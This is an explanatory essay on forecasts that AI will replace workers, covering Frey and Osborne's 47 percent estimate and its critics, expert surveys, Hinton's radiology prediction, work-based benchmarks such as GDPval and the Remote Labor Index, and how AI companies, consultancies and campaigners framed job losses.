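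Bookkeeping clerks scored 98 percent, meaning the classifier assigned a 98 percent probability that bookkeeping belongs with the occupations machines can do completely. The score is not the share of bookkeepers who will lose their jobs, or the share of their tasks that a machine can do. Everyone in an occupation that scores above 70 percent counts towards the 47 percent.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation that the experts had called automatable and one that they had not, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89 percent of the time. This showed that the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine features, but it could not show that the labels were right. A University of Oxford document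 promoting the study's influence describes the results as "at least self-consistent".

### The seventy labels

Everything else in the estimate depends on the experts' labels. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), the economists Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland point out that the experts labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors. O*NET's list of tasks for accountants includes interpreting records to give advice, and some of the tasks involve interviewing staff. It is hard to see how anyone who had read that list could have thought the equipment of 2013 could do all of it.

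The experts also assumed that the necessary data would be available, but collecting that data is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 non-manual, non-routine occupations that the experts called automatable, 12 score average or above on "getting information". Coelli and Borland suspect that technologists are naturally biased towards thinking that their own field will have large effects. They also question the choice of nine features from the 246 in O*NET, which Frey and Osborne did little to justify.

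Some of this criticism is now out of date. Coelli and Borland wrote that interpretation is usually considered beyond what AI can replace, but by 2026 language models could interpret a set of accounts. The label for accountants may have been too early rather than simply wrong, though the timing still matters because readers took the estimate to be about the next two decades.

The classifier's results sometimes overrode the experts' labels. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier classified the job as automatable. Osborne and Frey (2018) write in *Automation and the future of work* that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the classifier right. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019, and about two million Americans still work as waiters.

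### What the authors claimed about timing and job losses

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. They left out regulation, public resistance and the cost of machines relative to wages, and they considered only jobs that existed in 2010. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, they estimated how far displacement could go and ignored the productivity effect and new tasks.

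Other passages in the same study make stronger claims. They present the probability scale as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon". They also describe a first wave that would replace most workers in transport and logistics and the bulk of office support staff, followed by a plateau while engineers worked on the bottlenecks. Readers could reasonably take this for a forecast.

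In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction". Frey has also told the New Statesman that he was confident it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

They defended the size of the estimate by comparing it with the decline of farm work. More than 40 percent of the workforce was in agriculture in 1900, and less than 2 percent is now. Someone who had asked in 1900 which jobs machines could take over might well have estimated close to 47 percent, and would have been right. The comparison supports the estimate as a statement about technology, but it also shows that such a number is a poor guide to unemployment, since the farm jobs disappeared over several generations and people found other work.

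### Why other researchers got 9 and 14 percent

Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. The German economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) dropped this assumption in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They used a survey in which workers reported what they did at work, covering 21 countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They matched American workers in the survey to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, estimated how these varied with each worker's tasks and other characteristics, and used those estimates to give every worker a new probability. With the same cut-off of 70 percent, only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries. The share ranged from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

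They attribute this to the time that people in supposedly high-risk occupations spend on tasks that are hard to automate. Only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. The share is 4 percent among retail salespeople, whose jobs Frey and Osborne gave a 92 percent probability of automation.

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, repeated the estimate for 32 countries, using more detailed occupations and survey questions closer to the original bottlenecks. According to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), about 14 percent of jobs, held by over 66 million workers, had a probability of automation above 70 percent. Another 32 percent had a probability between 50 and 70 percent.

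Osborne and Frey replied that the 9 percent study considered not only workers' tasks but also their sex, education and income, which have nothing to do with machines. In that model, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is less likely to lose her work to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. This is a good objection, but it does not apply to the 14 percent study, which left such variables out. Osborne and Frey also doubted that the work of truck drivers or cashiers varies enough between employers to bring 47 percent down to 14, and complained that the OECD had not published figures showing that it does.

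Much of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, the probability above which a job counts as at risk. Frey and Osborne's classifier gave most occupations a probability close to 0 or 1, so the exact cut-off made little difference. The later models put many more jobs in the middle. In the OECD study, the median job had a 48 percent probability of being automatable, and lowering the cut-off from 70 percent to 50 percent would raise the share of jobs at risk from 14 percent to 46 percent without any change in the estimates of what machines can do.

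The argument about face-to-face contact is also weak because it assumes that a machine must do the job the way a person does. Frey and Osborne answered that firms simplify work to suit the machine, as farmers with different soils and climates all eventually changed their methods to use tractors. An online shop doesn't need a robot that can chat to customers, because people who buy there do without the chat. Mobile banking removed the teller's remaining work in the same way.

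Counting tasks gives a different impression from any of these numbers. The consultancy McKinsey concluded in 2017 that machines could fully automate about 5 percent of occupations, and could do at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. Someone could cite the first finding to reassure the public or the second to alarm it.

### From "could" to "will"

The change from a technical estimate to a forecast of job losses began at Oxford. The university announced the estimate in September 2013 under the headline *Half of jobs to be lost to computerisation?* (Oxford Martin School, 2013), but the text said only that nearly half of US jobs "could be susceptible". A British version of the estimate appeared a year later. The newspaper City AM opened its report by describing a third of jobs as "under threat", but its headline was *10.8m jobs set to be replaced by robots*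 (Bentley, 2014), and it said the process would take twenty years. The Christian Science Monitor's *If robots replace half of US workers, what role will humans play?* took the replacement as its starting point.

As people repeated the 47 percent estimate, they turned a classification of occupations into a count of lost jobs, changed "could" to "will", and replaced an unspecified period with a date. By the time Leslie Willcocks, a professor at the London School of Economics, set out to correct it, the popular version was that 47 percent of jobs would disappear by 2030, according to LSE's *No, Robots Aren't Destroying Half of All Jobs*.

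The lower estimates were also misread as forecasts of job losses, though none of the studies had estimated how many people would lose their jobs. Robotics and Automation News' *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018) included a warning of "considerable uncertainty" from the OECD's employment director, but only some way into the article. The OECD had invited the misreading by writing in a heading of its *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) that one in seven jobs "may be lost to automation". Even IZA World of Labor, which reported the 14 percent estimate as good news, wrote that fewer people were likely to lose their jobs than previously suspected.

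In 2015 the BBC turned the probabilities into a web page called "Will a robot take your job?", where people could look up their own occupation. It had 1.3 million views on its first day and 2 million within a week. President Obama's economic advisers matched the probabilities to wages, and the Bank of England's chief economist used the method to estimate that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk. Researchers who applied the American probabilities to other countries got 35 percent for Finland and 59 percent for Germany. Because the estimates differed, researchers later used them in a survey experiment to test how forecasts affect opinion.

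Frey told Axios in 2018 that "automation anxiety" was likely to lead to popular resistance to robots (*The anti-robot uprising is coming*). Axios considered Frey's own study one of the main reasons for the nervousness in Western capitals.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) checked the 14 percent estimate against the seven years after the survey it was based on, comparing employment in 2012 and 2019 across 38 broad occupations. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, and their productivity seems to have grown faster.

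The ranking therefore had some predictive value, although almost no occupation shrank, but it was far off for some occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the cut-off, yet their number grew faster than that of every other group except computing professionals. The number of paralegals, whom Frey and Osborne put in their high-risk group, also grew.

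Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities against changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. Once they took account of a simpler classification from 2003, which sorts occupations by whether they are routine and whether they are manual, the probabilities explained nothing further. Five years is a short test of an estimate for "a decade or two", and most of the machines Frey and Osborne had in mind were not yet on sale. By 2023, a decade after the estimate, US unemployment was close to its lowest level in fifty years.

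Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations now looks more doubtful than their 47 percent estimate. They expected machines to replace mainly low-paid workers with little education, and thought creative and social work would be safe. As evidence, they noted that computers struggled with social interaction even in plain text. Language models are now very good at conversation in text, while a robot that can clean an ordinary house is still hard to build. The Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets* reports that Frey and Osborne later found that jobs people can do remotely are more likely to be automated. The people who felt safest after looking up their jobs on the BBC's page in 2015 often did this kind of work.

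### Defining the goal of AI by employment

While economists were estimating how many jobs AI could take over, AI researchers had begun to define their goal in terms of jobs. Alan Turing's 1950 test asked whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of robotics at Stanford, thought this was the wrong measure. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson (2005) proposed an "employment test" instead. To pass it, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. The test made Simon's old forecast about "any work a man can do" measurable.

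Nilsson argued for a single system with modest built-in abilities that people could teach as they teach a new employee. He did not want researchers to pass the test with thousands of separate programs, one for each job. The single system he proposed is close to a general substitute for labour, since a machine that can learn any existing job could presumably learn new ones.

The definition was practical because people could apply it without settling what intelligence is, which philosophers still dispute. A company can tell, for example, whether its accounts are in order. A program also couldn't meet the definition with tricks that only fool a judge. Other researchers adopted similar wording. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance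 of such machines by 2040.

In April 2018 the AI company OpenAI made such a definition part of its purpose. Its Charter commits the company to making sure that artificial general intelligence, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits everyone. The definition is about what the systems can do, and the Charter does not call for people to lose their jobs. But under this definition, anyone who reports on the company's progress towards artificial general intelligence is also reporting on how much paid work its machines could take over.

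The definition doesn't specify which work counts. Machines already do most of the economically valuable work of 1900, because so much of it was on farms. If the list of jobs is fixed at some date, a machine could pass Nilsson's test and still leave plenty for people to do, but only a general labour substitute could pass if the list also includes whatever work people take up next. Frey and Osborne fixed their list at 2010, which is one reason their 47 percent estimate, even if accurate, would not have meant 47 percent unemployment.

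The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that measuring machines by how well they match people encourages engineers to build substitutes for workers. He thought machines that do what no person can do might create more value and leave workers with more bargaining power. An X-ray machine, for example, is useful because it shows doctors what they can't see themselves, but it would not count as progress on an employment test.

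### Every task or every occupation

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of what AI researchers expect. The first, in 2016, went to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the results. More waves followed in 2022 and 2023. Between 15 and 21 percent of those invited to each wave replied.

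Grace's team accidentally ran an experiment on wording in their surveys. They randomly assigned each researcher one of two questions. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider only what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, and to ignore jobs where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury.

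| Wave | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance: every task | Year with a 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. The date given for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in every wave of the survey it is about a lifetime later, and Grace and her colleagues do not know why.

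One likely cause is that the two questions brought different work to mind. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher) and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work, and then an even harder job, will probably give a later date than someone who has pictured "tasks". People may also think of a task as short and well defined, and of an occupation as including the judgement needed to decide which task comes next. In that case the later dates reflect doubts about whether machines can do a whole job, and these doubts should have affected the answers about tasks too.

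The gap makes the most quoted result, even odds by 2047, hard to interpret. The same survey supports a headline that AI researchers expect human work to last into the next century. The answers to the two wordings are closer at the 10 percent level. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2027, and the same chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2037.

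The forecast date for tasks became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and the date for occupations became 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. Forecasts that change this much in a year are better evidence of what had recently surprised researchers than of when machines will do all work. But they do show that by 2023 complete automation was a respectable expectation in the field under either wording.

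### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that he thought deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The NZ Herald quotes him comparing a radiologist to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" but has not yet looked down. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now."

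The forecast was reasonable for the task of reading images. Learning systems had recently become much better at recognising objects in photographs, and hospitals had millions of scans with a doctor's report attached. A year later, Stanford researchers announced a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of the four radiologists they compared it with. Andrew Ng, one of the team's leaders, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should worry about their jobs.

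AI made some medical students less willing to consider radiology. Gong and colleagues (2019) surveyed 322 students at Canadian medical schools. Only 29 percent agreed that AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68 percent thought it would reduce demand for them. Of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, one in six would not consider it because AI made them anxious. In a survey of 484 British students, Sit and colleagues (2020) found that 49 percent were less likely to consider radiology because of AI. Students with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond, and the surveys measured intentions, not applications. American training programmes did not run short of recruits, and in 2025 they offered a record 1,208 places, according to the researcher Deena Mousa (2025) in the magazine *Works in Progress*.

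Employment rose, contrary to the forecast. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI heavily, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Mousa puts the average radiologist's income in 2025 at $520,000, about 48 percent higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over that decade, so the real increase was about 9 percent. Christensen and colleagues (2025) counted 37,482 radiologists treating patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, in 2023. They projected that this number would rise by about 26 percent by 2055 even if the number of training places stayed the same.

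By 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Most checked one type of scan for one condition, and many were less accurate at hospitals whose machines and patients differed from those in the training data. Insurers and regulators were also reluctant to let software issue a diagnosis without a doctor.

Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. According to the NZ Herald, the US government lists 30 tasks for radiologists, including advising other doctors and counselling patients. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work, each radiologist could handle about 56 percent more patients. By Bessen's formula, the number of radiologists would then fall by 20 percent if the elasticity of demand were 0.5 and rise by 25 percent if it were 1.5. The formula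 is only a rough guide because patients rarely pay the full price of a scan, but demand for scans has grown quickly whenever they became faster and easier to get.

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His ten-year limit ran out in November 2026. He may still be right about the images, but his advice to stop training radiologists was much riskier than the forecast, because a new radiologist needs about five years of training after medical school. If American hospitals had taken no trainees from 2017, they would have had over 5,000 fewer radiologists by 2026, roughly one in seven, and no quick way to replace them.

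## 2022 to 2025: how AI was promoted as a replacement for workers

Hinton's forecast was about one profession, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, forecasts about AI and jobs covered almost everyone who works at a computer. Two new estimates made headlines in March 2023, one from researchers at OpenAI and the other from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, though neither forecast how many people would end up out of work.

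### What "exposed" meant

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how much American work such models could speed up. The title is a pun, because the models behind ChatGPT are generative pre-trained transformers and the paper argues that they are also general-purpose technologies, in the economists' sense.

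"GPTs are GPTs" counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well. Human annotators and OpenAI's own model GPT-4 applied this rule to the tasks in O*NET, the database Frey and Osborne had used. The annotators were mostly people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so few had done the jobs they were labelling.

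The results depend heavily on how much extra software one assumes. In a job with 20 tasks of equal length, the language model alone might halve the time for 3 tasks, and software that someone could build on top of it might do the same for another 8. The job would be 15 percent exposed if only the model counts, 55 percent if the future software counts in full, and 35 percent under the main measure, which counts those 8 tasks at half weight.

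By this main measure, about 19 percent of American workers had at least half of their tasks exposed, and around 80 percent had at least a tenth exposed. The share with at least half exposed fell to 3 percent when the annotators considered only the language model, and rose to as much as 49 percent when they counted all the additional software and other kinds of generative AI. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne had found.

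Having exposed tasks also does not mean that a job will be lost. If AI exactly halves the time for 11 of the 20 tasks in the example, the worker saves 27.5 percent of the week, although the job is "55 percent exposed". Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and they made no prediction about timing.

Goldman Sachs's economists also started from lists of tasks. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) estimated that about two-thirds of jobs in the United States and Europe were exposed to AI to some degree, and that AI could do up to a quarter of current work. They extended the estimate to the rest of the world and arrived at the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

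The figure of 300 million "equivalent" jobs is a sum of fractions. Four people who each have a quarter of their work exposed count as one job, even if all four keep theirs. Separately, the economists estimated that AI would replace 7 percent of jobs in the United States, or roughly 11 million. They assumed that AI would replace workers in occupations where at least half the work was exposed and assist workers in the less exposed ones. A different cut-off would have given a different number, as it did in the argument between Frey and Osborne and the OECD.

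Some reporters kept the bank's wording. RTTNews' *Generative AI Could Impact 300 Mln Jobs* reported that AI could "expose" 300 million jobs to automation. SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) described AI "automating about 300 million jobs over the next decade". The ten years probably came from the bank's separate forecast of productivity growth. SHRM's *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023) said the jobs "could be eliminated", although its next sentence said that new jobs had made up for such losses in the past. SHRM is the American association for human resources managers, and many of its readers decide whether to fill a vacancy.

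### Tests built from paid work

Exposure estimates are based on judgements about what AI could do. In 2025, two groups of researchers instead gave AI systems work that people are paid to do, and had people compare the results with a professional's.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose the 44 occupations with the highest total pay from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, considering only those where at least 60 percent of the work is digital. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for a customer who wants medical equipment. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled files from the AI and a human expert, then chose the better one or called it a tie.

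OpenAI ran this test, but a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then more than a year old, scored 13.7 percent, according to Futurism.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 projects that clients had already bought, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI. The projects included animations, floor plans, music and product designs. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, about $22 an hour. Each AI system received the client's brief and files, and judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

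| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by professionals | Past freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| First top score (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest top score (2026) | 84.9% (April) | 15.8% (July) |

The low first score on the Remote Labor Index encouraged sceptics. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* called it a "reality check" and stressed that AI failed at 97 percent of the projects. Nine months later, the best score was six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of the projects, or about 38. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of its comparisons on GDPval.

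Part of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index came from giving the AI more time, better software and feedback on its drafts. The first systems had an hour for each project and few of the programs they needed. By 2026, systems had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. An employer would use such tools too, so the later score is the better guide to what AI can do.

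The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, while the median project had cost its client $200. If every attempt used the full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950, well above the average price of a freelancer, and someone would still have to find the acceptable results. The true cost was lower because many attempts used less than the full budget, and it should fall as models get cheaper.

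Some newer results depend on AI judges, which are less reliable than human ones. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its ratings of older AI models matched people's. It then estimated that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 17.9 percent of the freelance projects, while human judges had found 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

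The same problem may affect GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI model compares the results and each system gets a rating like a chess player's. On this version, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,494, and systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts human experts at about 1,000. The 494-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 should beat an expert about 94 percent of the time, about ten percentage points more than in OpenAI's own test. For models released since July 2026, OpenAI has reported either this rating or no GDPval result, so the most recent models have no score directly comparable with the original 47.6 percent.

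### What a pass shows about a job

A score of 84.9 percent on GDPval means that professionals seldom prefer the human expert's version to the model's. It does not mean that the model fails at 15 percent of its work, because a second human expert, as good as the first, would presumably also lose a fair number of comparisons. AI has probably caught up with professionals on well-defined office tasks.

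But GDPval's tasks are already well defined. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that they give the AI all the information it needs and nothing else. An employee has to find the right files among hundreds, remember company policy, and ask a client what a vague request means. When GDPval's designers left out some of the context, the results got worse. They also excluded work that requires talking to other people or using a company's private software.

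Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even perfect scores would change office jobs without replacing them outright. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time giving AI instructions and checking its results, as programmers already do. Whether a firm then needs fewer people depends on how much more work its customers want.

AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer, so AI may not take over short tasks before longer ones. A model that finishes hours of illustration work in minutes may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly. A job that mixes many kinds of task is likely to include a few that are hard for AI, even if they look simple to the person who does them.

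A pass is better evidence about freelancers than about employees. A client who buys a logo wants only the logo, so an AI system that can produce an acceptable one can replace the freelancer for that job. But the index leaves out freelance work that involves dealing with clients directly, such as tutoring. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies gain from that finding, and it does not show whether a freelance illustrator will have enough work.

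### Developers, investors and legislators

The companies that build AI described its effect on jobs differently to different audiences. Their public statements were mostly reassuring at first. When OpenAI released GDPval, Futurism noted that the company wrote about AI that would "support people in the work they do every day" and avoided the subject of replacing them. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of job would be "totally, totally gone".

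The forecast that attracted the most attention came in May 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He urged companies and governments to stop "sugarcoating" the danger. He meant the warning largely for legislators, who he thought did not realise what was coming.

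Amodei gave no calculation, but the two parts of his forecast can be checked against each other. The American labour force was about 170 million people and unemployment was 4.2 percent. Raising it to 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed people, and raising it to 20 percent about 27 million. If they all came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs and none found other work, there would have to be between 20 and 54 million entry-level white-collar jobs to begin with. About 100 million Americans work in management, professional, sales and office occupations. The lower figure is plausible if a fifth of those jobs are entry-level. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, more than half would have to be entry-level, or many experienced staff would have to lose their jobs too.

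The forecast gave dates that can be checked, from May 2026 at the earliest to May 2030 at the latest. The first date passed without a rise in unemployment, and Lichtenberg reports that the US rate was still 4.2 percent in June. Amodei has changed his emphasis more than once since making the forecast.

For investors, the claim that AI will replace workers implies a large market. Companies spend far more on wages than on software, so a product that does workers' jobs could earn much more than one that competes with other programs. Mechanize, a start-up founded in April 2025 by three former researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI, made this argument openly. It said it aimed to automate the entire economy, and its announcement equated the potential market with workers' total earnings, roughly $18 trillion a year in the United States, or $60 trillion worldwide.

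Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to companies that train AI models. In them, a model practises a job and gets a score. The company began with programming, which is easy to score because running the code shows whether it works.

Total wages set a very generous upper limit on what such companies could earn. Suppose an AI system does $100 worth of someone's work for $10 in computing costs. If several companies offer such a system, competition pushes the price towards $10, and most of the other $90 goes to customers as lower prices or to employers as profit. A single company could charge much more, but only while nobody else could match its product.

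### Advertising to employers

In late 2024 the start-up Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Artisan sells an AI sales agent called Ava, which finds potential customers and emails them. In another advertisement, the company promised that its AI workers would not complain about work-life balance. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, conceded that the billboards were dystopian. Artisan was still recruiting people when it raised $25 million in April 2025.

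Artisan's billboards made a claim about all jobs, though its product, Ava, does only part of one. The exaggeration did Artisan little harm, because a small company mainly needs publicity, and angry people provided it for free by sharing pictures of the billboards. The intended buyers were managers with a budget for sales staff, but other workers also saw the billboards and had no way to tell how little the product could do.

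Larger companies made the same pitch with numbers. Klarna, a payments company and OpenAI customer, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Comparing software to a number of employees helps buyers estimate how much they might save, but it also expresses saved time as a number of people.

### Consultancies, the press and campaigners

Consultancies sell advice about new technology, so they gain when clients think a change is large and coming soon. In June 2023, McKinsey estimated that generative AI and other existing technology could automate activities that take up 60 to 70 percent of employees' time, up from its earlier estimate of about half. This was an estimate of technical potential, and McKinsey expected adoption to take decades. Goldman Sachs, writing for investors, said AI could eventually raise the world's annual output by 7 percent.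 Its estimate that 300 million jobs were exposed to automation was one step in that argument, but reporters made it the main story because far more of their readers had jobs than investments.

Some people who repeat the claim want to slow AI down. The Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance work, also has a public engagement team. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, from the center, introduces a tool that uses the job cuts companies attribute to AI to estimate lost wages per person in each state, and puts the result on a shareable card. The tool relies on what employers say about their own layoffs, which is much weaker evidence than the index provides. Campaigners and people selling AI want opposite things from the public, but both benefit if people believe that AI can replace workers soon.

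### Shorter weeks and optional jobs

A milder version of the claim is that people will work less. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said in October 2023 that the next generation would probably work three and a half days a week. The following month, Bill Gates suggested that a three-day week might be fine, and Elon Musk told the British prime minister that eventually nobody would need a job, though people could have one for personal satisfaction.

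Dimon's version, a three-and-a-half-day week, is modest. To produce as much as they now do in five days, people would need to produce 43 percent more per hour. That would take about 18 years if productivity grew by 2 percent a year, and about ten if AI added another 1.5 percentage points, as Goldman Sachs's economists thought it could. But as with Keynes's forecast, people may choose to buy more instead of working less.

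Once AI has saved labour, an employer can give everyone a shorter week or dismiss some of the staff. Ten people working three and a half days do as much as seven people working five, so the employer could keep all ten on shorter weeks or dismiss three. American employers usually prefer dismissals, because they pay for health insurance and training per employee. Workers who are hard to replace can insist on a shorter week, but the promise of more free time depends on AI making them easier to replace. A law could also require shorter weeks. In March 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to cut the standard American week to 32 hours with no loss of pay, but Congress did not pass it.

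In Musk's version, work becomes optional rather than just shorter, so people would need another source of income. He has spoken of a "universal high income" but has said little about who would pay for it. His promise of leisure therefore rests on the same forecast about machines as Amodei's, plus an unstated assumption about how governments will share out the proceeds.

### The dispute over motive

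Critics have long suspected that technology companies warn about their products to sell them, because a machine that could put half of all junior lawyers out of work sounds very capable and worth a high price. Scholars of technological promises would expect companies to make their largest claims when they most need investment, as AI companies did in these years.

In Fast Company's *Stop calling it inevitable*, Faisal Hoque objects to executives who say that jobs will "go away", as if nobody were removing them. He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that he will return the child only if the parents pay, so they should pay the ransom. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the kidnapper himself makes the second one true. In Hoque's view, Amodei is in a similar position when he worries publicly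 about job losses.

The comparison is imperfect because the kidnapper can end the crisis by letting the child go. Amodei argues that if Anthropic stopped, other companies would build the same systems almost as fast, and that if all Western companies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Hoque accepts that this pressure is real. Mechanize's founders go further in their essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, arguing that full automation will come whatever anyone decides, because inventions tend to appear once the technology they depend on exists.

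Competition may explain why no company can stop, but it does not determine how employers use AI or what governments reward. Fast Company's article cites work by Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than the equipment that replaces it. Correcting this could raise employment by as much as 4 percent. The figure may not apply to AI, because they studied machines that firms buy outright, and firms usually rent AI by subscription. Still, an employer who thinks replacing staff is inevitable is unlikely to ask whether the tax system makes it profitable.

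### The people behind the systems

Critics also complain that talk of replacement hides the people whose work makes AI possible. *Time* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, who took home less than $2 an hour, had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could teach its systems to recognise such material. That year Presto, an American company whose AI takes orders at drive-through restaurants, disclosed that human workers, many of them in the Philippines, helped with more than 70 percent of orders.

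At Presto, people were doing much of the work that customers thought a machine was doing, so the product was poor evidence that AI could replace order-takers. Some of the jobs had moved to a country with lower wages. The Kenyan workers, by contrast, helped train a system that then ran without them for millions of users. Their treatment is a serious matter, but AI could still replace other workers even though it needs people to train it.

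Tests of AI's ability to do paid work also depend on such labour. The Remote Labor Index paid freelancers an average of $41 for a past project, which it used to test whether AI could do their job. Brand and Burnham wonder whether low pay gave contributors enough reason to supply realistic work. Demand for this kind of labour may grow for a while, since models need people to show them what good work looks like for each new task, but it will provide lasting jobs only if there is always more to teach them.

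### How to tell a warning from a sales pitch

Amodei responded to the charge of hype by telling Axios that the makers of a technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and that sceptics should consider what happens if he is right. He also suggested taxing the revenue of AI companies, including his own, to help people who lose their jobs.

Many of his statements fit both explanations, because an executive who sincerely expects mass unemployment will talk about it often, and so will one who wants to impress investors. Better evidence comes from actions that a sincere person would take and a salesperson would avoid. Spending money to get a tax through Congress would be much more convincing than proposing it in an interview, especially if his company had to pay it before competitors did.

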